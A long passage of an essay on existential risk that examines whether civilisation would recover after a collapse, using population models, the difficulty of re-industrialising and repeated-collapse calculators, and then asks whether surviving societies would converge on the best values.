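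Recovery in this sense requires more than a return to earlier levels. Suppose the world's population is growing by 0.1% a year when a disaster halves it. It returns to its earlier size after about 700 years, but without the disaster it would have doubled by then. If growth continues at the same rate in both cases, the damaged world stays half the size of the undamaged one for ever. It catches up only if it grows faster for a time, or if the undamaged world reaches a limit and stops growing.

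To compare ways of spending money, Alexandrie and Eden suppose that governments care about the people alive now and already spend where they save the most current lives per dollar. An extra dollar would then save as many current lives whichever risk it went to. For someone who cares about all future people, the risks would differ only in how lasting the losses would be. Alexandrie and Eden measure this by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster would eliminate by the percentage of current lives it would eliminate. Extinction scores 1. A disaster that killed half of everyone now but eliminated only 1% of all present and future lives would score 0.02.

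They tested Recovery in three standard models of how many children people have.

- In the social determinants model, norms about family size decide the matter, and wealth makes no difference. If half of everyone dies, the population stays half as large as it would have been until the norms change. Disasters of every size score 1.
- In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, a fixed supply of natural resources limits the population. After a disaster each survivor has more land and income, and so can afford more children. Fertility stays above replacement until the population is back at its limit. Recovery holds, and disasters short of extinction score below 1.
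- In the Barro–Becker model, people get satisfaction from their own consumption and from having children who will live well, and children cost both goods and working time. Disasters can score above or below 1.

The third result comes from two opposing effects. If a disaster kills people but leaves machines and buildings standing, each survivor has more capital to work with, so wages and wealth rise. Greater wealth lets people afford more children, but higher wages lead them to have fewer, because parents give up more income for every hour they spend on childcare. This model has no fixed natural resource to push the population back towards a limit.

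With standard values for the model's parameters, Alexandrie and Eden found that the population partly recovers if the initial loss is under about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The effect is strongest when about 35% of people die, which eventually leaves the population more than 80% smaller. They concluded only that a disaster short of extinction could score above 1, and warned against stronger conclusions because the parameters are uncertain.

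Their more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and ruins half the factories, houses and roads. If doubling all inputs doubles output, halving them leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged. Parents have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population is permanently half what it would have been, and the war scores 1. The same reasoning reverses Parfit's ranking for a war that destroys 99% of both, because that war would eliminate 99% of future people and killing everyone would eliminate only the remaining 1%.

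To show that the possibility is not merely theoretical, Alexandrie and Eden also described a project that would save a life with malaria nets, for about $5,000, and give that person an average share of the world's capital, for about $40,000. If population kept the same proportional increase for ever, and 10²⁴ people were still to come, each $100 would add about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, roughly a thousand times a published estimate for spending on biosecurity. They did not think the figure reliable, because it requires the Barro–Becker model to hold indefinitely. It is more useful as an illustration of how much any such calculation depends on assumptions about how long effects last.

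One reader pointed out in an EA Forum post on the chapter that protection against disasters can't be limited to those of one size. Spending on pandemic preparation, for example, makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely. This makes it harder to score work on extinction separately from work on smaller disasters, but it doesn't settle whether preventing extinction should come first.

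The models differ most over natural resources. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists widely consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, because industry has made land less of a constraint and families have shrunk as they have grown richer. But a severe collapse would undo much of that. Survivors who lived by farming would have far more good land per person than before. The model was designed for societies like theirs, so it fits a world of 80 million farmers better than one that has lost a third of its people and kept its cities. Once the farmers' descendants industrialised, their families might shrink as ours have, but that would also happen without a collapse.

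Recovery in the strict sense depends on whether population reaches a limit in the very long run. Alexandrie and Eden mention that it might, either because evolution favours people who want many children or because artificial intelligence leads to rapid growth in machines until energy or land runs short. Even if it does, adding to the natural resources that set the limit would raise population permanently, so preventing extinction would not be the only permanent gain.

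### Farming and industry a second time

Farming is the easier of the two to recover. People in several separate parts of the world invented it within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the main obstacle had been the lack of a warm, stable climate. Ord observed that civilisation itself has arisen independently at least seven times. Survivors would not have to invent farming again, and they would inherit crops and animals that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. The main threat to recovering farming is a change in climate that outlasts the collapse. Warming from greenhouse gases could persist for many thousands of years, and nobody has farmed in a much hotter world.

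Industry would be harder to rebuild because the first industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to dig, and people have burned much of it. Bostrom used this as an example of how a collapse could be permanent. MacAskill counted it as a reason to leave coal in the ground. He put the chance of recovering from a disaster that killed 99% of people at 95% or more with present resources, and below 90% if the accessible fossil fuels were gone. Ord was less worried because he thought abandoned mines and stockpiles would make coal easier to get than in the eighteenth century, and reforging iron from old railings would be much easier than smelting ore.

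Without coal, people could turn to charcoal, which they make by heating wood with little air. It burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazil still uses it to do so. Growing the wood takes a lot of land, which is the usual objection to charcoal. The historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates imply that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in 1850 would have taken a forest larger than England, or a little over a hectare per inhabitant. But after a collapse that killed 99% of people, the world's four billion hectares of forest would come to about 50 hectares per survivor. Wood would run short only after the population had grown a great deal, and by then people might have built dams and wind turbines. So a slower and more expensive industrial revolution is more likely than none, although nobody has ever industrialised this way.

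A second worry is that the first industrial revolution was a fluke. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery by the eleventh century, but did not industrialise. Some historians think Britain succeeded through an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. Others think growing markets would have led to industry somewhere before long. These views are hard to decide between because British methods spread so quickly through trade and imitation that no other society had time to develop its own.

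About 10,000 years passed between the first farms and the first factories. If industry arises by chance at a constant rate, that suggests an average wait of roughly 10,000 years. But even if the average wait were 100,000 years, there would be about a 10% chance of industry arising within 10,000. The fact that industry did arise doesn't help much in estimating the wait either, because anyone able to ask the question lives in a history where it did.

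Humanity could survive a long wait for industry to return. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from how long humans have existed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, and below 1 in 870,000 if the record of earlier human species is included. If industry took 10,000 years to return on average, the probability of its returning before extinction would be about 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. If it took 100,000 years on average, the probabilities would be about 47% and 90%. Both calculations assume that the survivors' descendants are as hardy and as widely spread as early humans were.

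All these waits are probably longer than recovery would take, because survivors would know what to aim for. The Romans did not know that electric motors were possible, but survivors would have the motors themselves and books that explain them. Ord and MacAskill both gave weight to this surviving knowledge and material.

Even so, people can lose a skill while examples of what it produced are still in front of them. Europeans lived beside Roman concrete buildings for over a thousand years without being able to make concrete as the Romans had. The inhabitants of the Torres Islands in the Pacific stopped making seagoing canoes, which left them isolated. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because a skill can disappear when the few people who have it die or teach it badly. Books preserve knowledge of germ theory or crop rotation much better than they preserve surgery or precision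 machining, which people learn largely by working beside someone who already knows how.

### Which steps carry the doubt

80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports Rodriguez's estimate of a 90–97% chance that civilisation would eventually recover from a nuclear disaster that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people. It also warns that there is so little research on the question that all of this could be mistaken. Her figure and MacAskill's support each other less than they seem to, because she worked for him as a researcher on his book.

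For the whole chain to hold with 95% probability, the five steps must average about 99% each. Survival and farming may well reach that after a disaster that kills no more than 99% of people, since people have managed both many times, in many climates, starting with far less. Any 99% estimate for industry rests on judgement, because industrialisation has happened only once. Population recovery looks secure while survivors live as farmers, but much less secure in a society that keeps its contraceptives, schools and cities, because no country in Geruso and Spears's records has yet recovered from low fertility.

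## Does rebuilding restore the value of the future?

Suppose a nuclear war destroys industrial society, and a thousand years later the survivors' descendants have recovered our current population and technology. They still have to get through their own era of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, possibly with scarcer fuel and fertiliser, and the state that industrialised them may be a slave-owning empire. Their chance of a good future could be much lower than ours is today, about the same, or higher.

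In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Beckstead described a common view that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, and that its long-term prospects would be relatively unchanged. He associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and with parts of the effective altruism movement.

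If the view is right, it gives some support to Dichotomy. A war that killed 90% of people would delay the future by a few thousand years, and on Bostrom's reasoning a delay of that length loses almost no value. The future would still be worth nearly as much as it would have been without the war, rather than 0.5 or 0.8 as much. The same would be true of other disasters short of extinction, and only extinction would leave the future without value.

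Recovery gives Dichotomy only limited support, because full recovery removes only one source of middling futures. If civilisations end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, whether they have recovered from a disaster or never suffered one, then recovery is complete but Dichotomy is still false. This may be why *Beyond Existential Risk* does not include recovery among the three arguments for Dichotomy it examines. Those arguments are about how good surviving societies would become, which is what a defender of Dichotomy mainly has to show.

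### A model with several attempts

A small model shows how much depends on the prospects of a recovered civilisation. All its numbers are illustrative. Treat history as a series of attempts to reach a secure and flourishing civilisation, and say that each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- success, with probability 0.7
- extinction, with probability 0.1
- collapse, with probability 0.2.

After a collapse, survivors recover and try again with probability 0.9. Otherwise they never do, and the future is lost.

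Let F be the chance of eventual success across all attempts. Success comes either on this attempt or after a collapse and a recovery, so F = 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.9 × F). That gives F = 0.7/(1 − 0.18), or 0.854. If a collapse happened tomorrow, the chance would fall to 0.9 × 0.854 = 0.768. This loss of 0.085 is 10% of the loss from extinction, which would reduce the chance from 0.854 to zero.

That 10% is the chance that survivors never recover. If every recovered civilisation has the same prospects as ours, a collapse does long-run harm only when survivors fail to recover, so it would do none if recovery were certain.

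Now suppose that later attempts are harder. Each one succeeds with probability 0.4, ends in extinction with probability 0.2 and collapses with probability 0.4, and survivors of these later collapses recover with probability 0.7. A civilisation that has recovered once then has a chance of success of 0.4/(1 − 0.28) = 0.556. Our own chance falls only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.556) = 0.80. But a collapse now would reduce it to 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.50, a loss of 0.30, which is 37.5% of the loss from extinction.

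The chance of recovering from the first collapse is 90% in both versions. In general, suppose survivors recover with probability r, a recovered civilisation succeeds with probability L, and civilisation would have succeeded with probability F without the collapse. A collapse then loses 1 − (r × L/F) of the expected value that extinction would lose. Estimates such as Rodriguez's 90–97% are of r. Even if r were 1 in the harder version, a collapse would lose over 31% of what extinction would, because the survivors would be starting again from a worse position.

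### Published models of repeated collapse

Arepo, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, has built two calculators on the same idea, described in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024). They model civilisation as moving between a preindustrial state, an industrial state, a "time of perils", a multiplanetary state and an interstellar state, with extinction also possible. The time of perils begins when people have weapons that could destroy their civilisation and lasts until they have self-sustaining settlements on more than one planet. The user supplies a probability for each move, and the calculators work out the chance of eventually becoming interstellar, a state Arepo treats as safe from extinction.

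The simple calculator gives every civilisation at the same level of technology the same prospects. The full calculator has about 65 parameters and lets prospects change after each collapse, for example because an earlier civilisation has burned the coal. It also allows for smaller setbacks, such as a depression that delays progress by ten years and so keeps the world in danger for longer. Arepo supplied all but one set of inputs. The other came from David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

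| Calculator and inputs | Chance of success now | Chance after a fall to a preindustrial state | Cost of the fall, as a share of extinction's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Arepo | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Full, Arepo's pessimistic case | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Full, Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Full, Arepo's optimistic case | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

(The last column comes from unrounded probabilities, so it does not always match the other two exactly.)

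Arepo also calculated the harm of a milder collapse, in which people keep the technology of the early industrial revolution. In the optimistic case, this is only 2% as bad as extinction, so nearly all the harm of the deeper collapse comes from the difficulty of regaining industry. In the pessimistic case, which is closer to Arepo's own best guess, it is 35% as bad. Most of the deeper collapse's harm would then remain even if survivors never lost industry, because the danger comes from going through the time of perils again.

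Smaller shocks cause small but measurable losses. In Arepo's two cases, a war between great powers that stayed non-nuclear reduced the future's value by roughly 0.1% to 2% as much as extinction would, depending on how the war was represented. If such a war is a hundred times as likely as extinction, even a loss in the middle of that range makes it a comparable long-run concern.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) argues that the next attempt might be harder because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. It burns fossil fuels, washes phosphorus into the sea and leaves its refined metal to corrode. The next civilisation must spend more effort on everything it extracts, so it develops more slowly and spends longer in the time of perils. Arepo calls this slowing "friction", and with friction of 4, each step takes four times as long as it took us.

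If the annual risk of collapse is constant, the chance of avoiding collapse is (1 − annual risk) raised to the power of the number of years. Suppose our time of perils, which began in 1945, would last 120 years. We would have about 40 years left, while a recovered civilisation would face 120 years multiplied by its friction. The table applies the formula to two of Arepo's risk levels and shows how much lower the recovered civilisation's chance would be than ours.

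| Friction | Length of the second time of perils | Loss at 0.1% annual risk | Loss at 0.3% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 years | 8% | 21% |
| 1.4 | 170 years | 12% | 32% |
| 4 | 480 years | 36% | 73% |
| 16 | 1,920 years | 85% | Over 99% |

Even with no friction, a collapse causes a long-run loss, because civilization would have to get through the 80 dangerous years we have already survived again. With high friction, a single collapse is nearly as bad as extinction, which is Arepo's main conclusion. The figures overstate the loss a little, since they count only success without a further collapse. If every collapse led to recovery and another attempt, the 36% loss would fall to about 32%.

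How much to believe this depends mainly on friction, which Arepo admits is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested informally that leftover refined materials might make things easier for a second civilisation than they were for ours. Arepo replied that this benefit would come only once, and that most of it would be lost if rebuilding took more than a few centuries. A reader objected that scarcity mainly affects whether people can rebuild at all, and that once they have regained advanced technology, they should be as well placed as we are.

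The reader's objection seems right about some resources but not others. A society that has already built a nuclear and solar economy no longer needs easy coal, but it still needs phosphorus to grow food. High friction also requires a civilisation with modern weapons to stay on one planet for many centuries, with the same risk of collapse every year. Keeping that risk constant leaves out the possibility that, over nearly two thousand years, people might learn to control their weapons, especially if they lived among the ruins of a society that had not.

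The calculators also rely on this kind of guesswork. Arepo acknowledges that the inputs are guesses, but argues for using the calculators because anyone who works only on extinction already relies on such guesses without stating them. Research on recovery gives less guidance than it appears to. Rodriguez published some probabilities that survivors would regain industry, but *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* reports that she now thinks her conclusion was too optimistic and does not feel able to say by how much.

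Both calculators also leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, as a separate factor. If AGI quickly led to either extinction or lasting security, the time of perils might end within decades, and a model with a steady annual risk would fit badly. The largest omission here is the quality of the future, because both models give becoming interstellar the same value whoever does it.

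### Worse successors or better ones

Beckstead guessed that full recovery was significantly more likely than not, but he saw a general reason for doubt. Along with scientific progress, the last few centuries brought social progress, such as democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery, that might not happen again. Historians already disagree about whether industry was bound to arise, and Beckstead expected even less agreement about whether the social progress was.

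Past disasters don't settle whether rebuilding would restore the value of the future. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed far more, but it struck before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. GiveWell compares humanity's position to that of someone looking after a sapling without knowing how trees work. Cutting off 40% of the branches might not kill it, but the owner could hardly be confident it would still grow into a great redwood.

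Beckstead also described some ways recovery could go wrong. If a disaster hit hardest in the few regions that are strong in innovative science, research might stall for decades. Meanwhile, people could keep using and spreading existing weapons, so the danger would continue while progress towards safety stopped. An authoritarian regime might also gain power while the world was weak, and later technology might make that power permanent.

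MacAskill and Denkenberger discussed the same danger in the comments on MacAskill's EA Forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). Denkenberger thought that preparing for disasters would do the most long-term good by improving the future if humanity survives, including by lowering the risk of global totalitarianism, rather than by preventing extinction. MacAskill agreed that disasters could do this kind of harm. He said a nuclear war would destroy many of the leading democracies in North America and Europe, and he thought the world was already more democratic than it would be on average if history were rerun many times.

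In the worst wars, the argument from targeting is weaker than it looks, because the places most likely to keep farming through a nuclear winter include Australia and New Zealand, which are stable democracies. A pandemic would not single out democracies at all. The point about the average applies to any disaster that makes society start again. If the present is better than a typical result, a fresh start will probably be worse. But we have only one history to judge by, and survivors would have books that the first farmers lacked, on constitutions and the case against slavery as well as on engines.

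Brian Tomasik, whose ethics gives priority to reducing suffering, put more weight on cooperation. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), he called severe catastrophes "a roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society develops. He argued that war tends to speed up technology, make governments take greater risks to develop it first and leave rivals unwilling to cooperate. For example, most countries that built nuclear weapons did so during or after a conflict. He feared a similar race to build AGI, in which the winner would impose its own aims and other groups would lose the chance of a compromise that would have given each of them more of what it wanted.

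Several arguments suggest that a rebuilt civilisation could be better than ours. Simon Knutsson, whom Tomasik quotes, pointed out that survivors would have to cooperate to colonise space, so those who managed it might be more peaceful than we are. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson hold that growth at the technological frontier requires institutions that include most people, which suggests that societies capable of shaping the far future would tend to have such institutions. A shared danger can also unite enemies, as when states founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another like it. And some political scientists believe that oil and minerals help autocrats stay in power, in which case a world that had used up its oil might be freer.

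Tomasik had answers to most of these. A rebuilding society could stop its members fighting one another through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty that excluded outsiders. China has advanced technology without democracy, and he thought competition between states made technology more inevitable than democratic government. Researchers dispute whether oil makes governments more authoritarian, and some think the causation runs the other way because authoritarian governments exploit their resources faster. These replies show that cooperative and humane institutions might not return, but not that worse ones are more likely than better ones after a long recovery.

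The case for expecting harm is stronger when a disaster is large but leaves technology intact. After a war that killed a billion people, the survivors would still have laboratories and arsenals, and they would make any lasting decisions due that century in a poorer and more hostile world. A collapse back to farming would postpone those decisions for centuries, until long after the grievances of the war had faded. So the disaster that is easier to recover from could do more damage to values per death.

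Modest changes in quality make a large difference to the illustrative model's results. In the version where all attempts are equally likely to succeed, if success after any collapse is worth 20% less than success without one, a collapse loses about 25% as much expected value as extinction, instead of 10%. If success after a collapse is instead worth 14% more, a collapse loses no expected value. Above 14%, a collapse would improve the long-run future in expectation, leaving aside the people it killed. There is too little evidence on whether values would get better or worse to rule out that conclusion, though few people would accept it.

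Even if industry recovers after a collapse, long-run prospects will be unchanged only if societies with very different starting points end up about equally good, or if the present is no better a starting point than the one survivors would have.

### What recoverability does to priorities

The easier it is to recover from a collapse, the less preventing one adds to the value of the far future. In the first version of the model, if survivors always recover, the chance of eventual success is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and the remaining 0.125 is the chance of extinction. Preventing collapses would then add nothing in the long run, although it would still save billions of lives.

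The model counts success as worth 1. If successful civilisations average only 0.4, low quality accounts for 0.525 of the shortfall and extinction for only 0.125. Confidence in recovery therefore removes the case for prioritising recoverable collapses over extinction, but not the case for prioritising the quality of successful futures, which accounts for a larger loss. It also slightly weakens the case for improving today's values, because a fifth of successful futures in this example come after at least one collapse, which might erase the improvement.

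If recovery is incomplete, priorities depend on how often lesser disasters happen as well as on how much harm they do. Beckstead argued for a "dual focus" on catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions and on those that kill everyone. He thought the former were much more likely for almost every kind of risk, except possibly AI, and guessed that the total long-run risk from each was roughly similar. The 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, which Center on Long-Term Risk cites, gives some figures for the comparison. The last column below shows how bad a disaster that killed over a billion people but not everyone would have to be, relative to extinction, for the two to matter equally.

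| Source of disaster | Median chance of over a billion deaths | Median chance of extinction | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Weapons made with nanotechnology | 10% | 5% | 100% |

These are old opinions, and subtracting one median from another is crude. Many disasters that kill a billion people would also fall well short of a collapse. But because the ratios differ between risks, the same view about recovery can lead to different priorities. Someone who thinks such a disaster is 5% as bad as extinction should worry more about the lesser disaster from natural pandemics, but more about extinction from engineered ones.

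The way a disaster changes people's values can be a reason to prevent it without being a reason to help survivors recover. Tomasik distinguished preventing a war, which avoids the hostility it would cause, from building a shelter, which only ensures that someone survives. He did not consider shelters clearly beneficial, because he thought survivors might spread suffering into space. In 2015 he also withdrew his support for preventing catastrophes other than those from AGI, because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, had a real chance of causing extinction. People who expect the future to be good would see that chance as a reason to prevent these catastrophes.

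MacAskill's *Better Futures* has a section on preventing sub-extinction catastrophes, alongside topics such as AI rights and the governance of space. He was less sure about resilience, and asked Denkenberger to explain how preparing for a disaster would improve values after it. Denkenberger answered that desperate people behave badly, and that in a nuclear winter he expected countries to ban food exports and fight over what was left. He argued that if governments knew beforehand that they could feed everyone by cooperating, more of them might cooperate, and that a less violent aftermath would make a totalitarian regime less likely to follow. If he is right, emergency food planning could improve the long-run future even in disasters that humanity was certain to survive.

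## Would surviving societies converge on what is best?

If societies with very different starting points all ended up about equally good, it would matter little which of them survived or how often they had to rebuild. Bostrom's 2013 reply to Beckstead relied partly on a similar idea, that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course, but he stated it in half a sentence and did not argue for it.

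In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare convergence to gravity. An object passing a planet either escapes or comes so close that it falls the rest of the way. Similarly, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%, while worse ones drift towards zero. They call this a wide basin of attraction. It would support Dichotomy because no civilisation would stay between the two extremes for long.

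To follow this path, a civilisation's people must find out what is good, care enough to act on it, and be able to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine these conditions in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume near-best futures are a narrow target, but they don't conclude that people are bound to miss it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

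### Finding out what is good

Some people think humanity mostly agrees already. People with very different views want health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, so agreement about them is weak evidence that people share the same aims. Someone who thinks only pleasure makes a life good and someone who thinks only satisfied desires do will both want to cure malaria. But if they could design new kinds of life, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would consider those lives almost worthless.

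People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement comes from pressure rather than reflection. In 1890, after years of pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

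Past moral progress is another reason for hope. Most societies now reject slavery, and the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, has found a general shift towards secular values and self-expression as countries grow richer. But anyone who judges history by modern values will find that it has moved towards them, and people with a different standard may judge it differently. A utilitarian, for example, might regret the move to small families, since the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility had never fallen below four children per woman. Much past progress also came from groups who protested on their own behalf, which is impossible for chickens and for people who will exist only if someone decides to create them.

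These points weaken the inference from past progress, but they don't show that progress will stop. Moral realism would be a better reason to expect convergence. It is the view that there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, a sufficiently capable civilisation might discover those facts much as it discovers the laws of chemistry, perhaps with help from AI systems that reason about ethics better than any human.

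Still, realism does not imply convergence, because people might never discover the moral facts or even try to. People could also converge if realism were false. In the example from *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a Kantian who denies that there are moral facts and a realist who affirms them could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are the truth. Bostrom's suggestion depends on the prediction that people's moral beliefs will converge, which a realist can reject.

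One reader of the 2026 paper argued online that well-meaning people should come to agree whatever the moral facts are. Suppose everyone in a group wants to do what is right but is unsure what that is, and so gives some probability to each of several moral theories. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they have seen different evidence. Once the group's members have pooled what they know, they should therefore roughly agree on how probable each theory is and aim at similar outcomes.

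The reader acknowledged that this works only for people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. If one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information will not settle their dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people want the good *de dicto*, because few act as though they might be deeply ignorant about morality.

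The argument also works only if people start from similar probabilities. Suppose Ann gives a theory a 90% chance of being true and Ben gives it 10%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Ann's probability rises to 99% and Ben's only to 53%. More evidence of the same kind would eventually bring them together, but in ethics people also disagree about what counts as evidence. Someone who trusts intuitions about particular cases and someone who prefers simple principles may draw opposite lessons from the same example.

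Even if all surviving societies agreed, they could be wrong. Suppose they all settled on the same mistaken view and ended up at 0.3 on the scale. Futures would then fall into two clusters, as a defender of Dichotomy expects. But correcting the mistake before it spread might triple the value of the future without changing the risk of extinction.

If there are no moral facts, the correct view for a person might be the one they would hold after reflecting in an ideal way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think different people would be very unlikely to reach the same view this way. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want only the greatest total of pleasure over pain, would have to agree on which of a vast range of experiences are best to converge, including many experiences no human has ever had. They might also reflect in different ways, for example by giving different weight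 to their first intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack, and consider shared human nature much too weak a guide.

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, raises a related problem for theories on which moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. If the advisers can still disagree about how to rank outcomes, defenders of these theories have to explain what the moral facts are in such cases.

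One argument for convergence appeals to human nature: all creatures are drawn to some experiences and driven away from others, so reflection might lead them to similar values. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that people already value some experiences they find unpleasant, such as exhausting exercise. Another argument is that, after reflection, people might also want others' preferences to be satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend for ever, because that much reflection could change both people beyond recognition.

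### Wanting it enough

People who know what is good may still not do it. On some theories of moral judgement, nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at least slightly motivated not to do it. In that case, someone who is happy with their present aims has a reason not to find out what morality requires. On other theories, people can hold a moral belief without being moved by it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral realism makes this problem worse, because moral facts that don't depend on human wishes could be very alien to those wishes. Most people might suspect that, after ages of impartial reflection, they would conclude that they should give a stranger the money for their partner's birthday present, but they would buy the present anyway.

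A more hopeful argument is that people might need to care only a little if they were rich enough. Let x be what a person spends on themselves and y what they spend on moral goods, and suppose their utility is

U = f(x) + g(y).

Here f is concave, so each additional dollar adds less than the one before, and g is roughly linear, so saving a second life counts for about as much as saving the first. Economists call these preferences quasilinear.

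For example, measure money in thousands of dollars a year, and let f(x) = 1,000 ln x and g(y) = y. Another $1,000 a year then adds about 1,000/x if the person keeps it and 1 if they give it away. At an income of $50,000, keeping it adds about 20 times as much, so they give nothing. The two uses add the same amount when x reaches 1,000, or $1 million a year, and the person spends everything above that on moral goods.

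| Yearly income | Spent on oneself | Spent on moral goods | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $99 million | 99% |
| $50 billion | $1 million | $49.999 billion | 99.998% |

Someone who cared a thousand times less about moral goods would keep the first $1 billion a year for themselves instead of the first $1 million. With an income of $1 trillion, they would still give away 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make the people who decide society's course millions or billions of times richer than people are today. On this argument, anyone with more than negligible moral concern would then spend nearly everything on moral goods.

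*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts much of this reasoning but not the conclusion. With enough wealth, people will spend most of their resources on whichever wants diminish most slowly, but these need not be moral ones. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Suppose the person in the example can also buy more years of life. If each unit of money spent that way adds 1.1, they will spend nothing on moral goods at any income. If it adds 0.9, they will give away everything above $1 million, as before. So a small difference in the strength of two wants can decide how someone uses almost all their wealth.

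Competition for rank can also absorb unlimited wealth. A person who wants to be the richest is satisfied once they are, but if many people in a society want this, they can never all be satisfied. Two rivals who each want more galaxy-sized monuments than the other, for example, will keep building them.

People with moral aims may also have the wrong ones. In the example, y could be spending on endless temples to a favourite god. Someone who sincerely gives away 99.998% of a fortune for that purpose may do no more good than someone who keeps it all.

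Billionaires' giving provides a rough test of this argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If they had the preferences in the example, they would give away nearly all of it. They may plan to give later, want to keep control of their companies, or have a much higher threshold, so the figure does not refute the argument, but it gives no sign that moral spending takes over once people are very rich.

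Wealth might also pass to people who care about the distant future, because they save more. Suppose two groups start equally rich, but one group's wealth grows by 5% a year while the other spends more and its wealth grows by 3%. The patient group will own about 72% of the total after 50 years and over 99.9% after 500. But a miser or a religious zealot can be just as patient as an altruist, and the most important decisions may come long before the 500 years are up.

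Perhaps society can reach a very good future without anyone aiming at the good. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, and humanity has become vastly richer although few people set out to enrich it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would produce everything of value in this way. Self-interested people have little reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them, and they might create digital servants that are useful to them but miserable. Useful things such as knowledge may also be good in themselves, but self-interest may produce too little of them. Someone who wants books only for their usefulness will end up with fewer than someone who loves owning them.

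### The immortal dictator

MacAskill and Assadi test the convergence argument by imagining an immortal dictator who holds all the power in the world. The dictator has no rivals, so neither competition nor cultural evolution can push society in a direction the dictator opposes. The dictator's ordinary selfish wants were satisfied long ago, and there is nobody to compete with for rank. If knowledge and wealth reliably led people to do what is best, they should do so here. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay thought even a dictatorship would have a good chance of a mostly-great future.

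*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this as very implausible. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. A dictator who expected moral arguments to persuade them could avoid hearing those arguments, or could irreversibly commit the world's resources to some other purpose.

This is a strong objection to the claim that every surviving society ends up near the best, but Bostrom claimed only that many *sufficiently good* ones do. He could reply that a dictatorship is not sufficiently good, and that a cruel or indifferent dictator would be an existential catastrophe. That reply doesn't cover a dictator who devotes 40% of the world's resources to what is in fact best and the rest to personal monuments. If value is proportional to resources, that future would be worth about 0.4, and nothing would raise or lower it. We cannot say how likely such a ruler is, but people often have both selfish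 and moral aims, including citizens of free societies.

Unlike the dictator, most people who know and want what is best will also face obstacles to bringing it about. Evolutionary pressures might shape society without anyone choosing the result. False beliefs about the world might spread so easily, and discourage doubt so well, that a civilisation never recovers from them. Or earlier decisions might have made the best futures unattainable.

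### Could a minority get there by trade?

In the same reply to Beckstead, Bostrom hoped for a civilisation that could settle moral questions where possible and find mutually beneficial compromises where it could not. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider compromise the most likely route to a mostly-great future. They ask whether such a future could come about if only a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million people weighted by power, ended up with the right moral view and the will to act on it.

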